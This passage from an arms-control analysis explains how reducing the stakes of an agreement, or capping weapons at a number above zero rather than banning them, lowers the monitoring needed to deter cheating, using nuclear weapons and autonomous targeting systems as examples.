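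The last option is to shrink the stakes. This lets the states rely on a weaker alarm only if it cuts the gain from cheating by a larger proportion than the value of complying. If both fall by half for B, the alarm must still sound 21 percent of the time, and the smaller bargain only limits what A loses if B cheats. If A and B both removed their most sensitive data, so that the net cost of sharing fell from 1 to 0.5 while its value to the receiver stayed at 3, the required alarm rate would fall from 21 to 14 percent.

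Limits can follow the same logic. Coe and Vaynman point out that an agreement limiting a state to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowing it none, since a few hidden weapons matter less to a state that already has a hundred. Similarly, one secret autonomous targeting system would be very valuable under a total ban, but much less so if each side could field a modest number for use only against incoming missiles. Such a limit would still permit some of the dangers a ban was meant to remove. It also would not help against a breakthrough that is decisive on its first use, because a hidden copy would be dangerous no matter how many each side was allowed.
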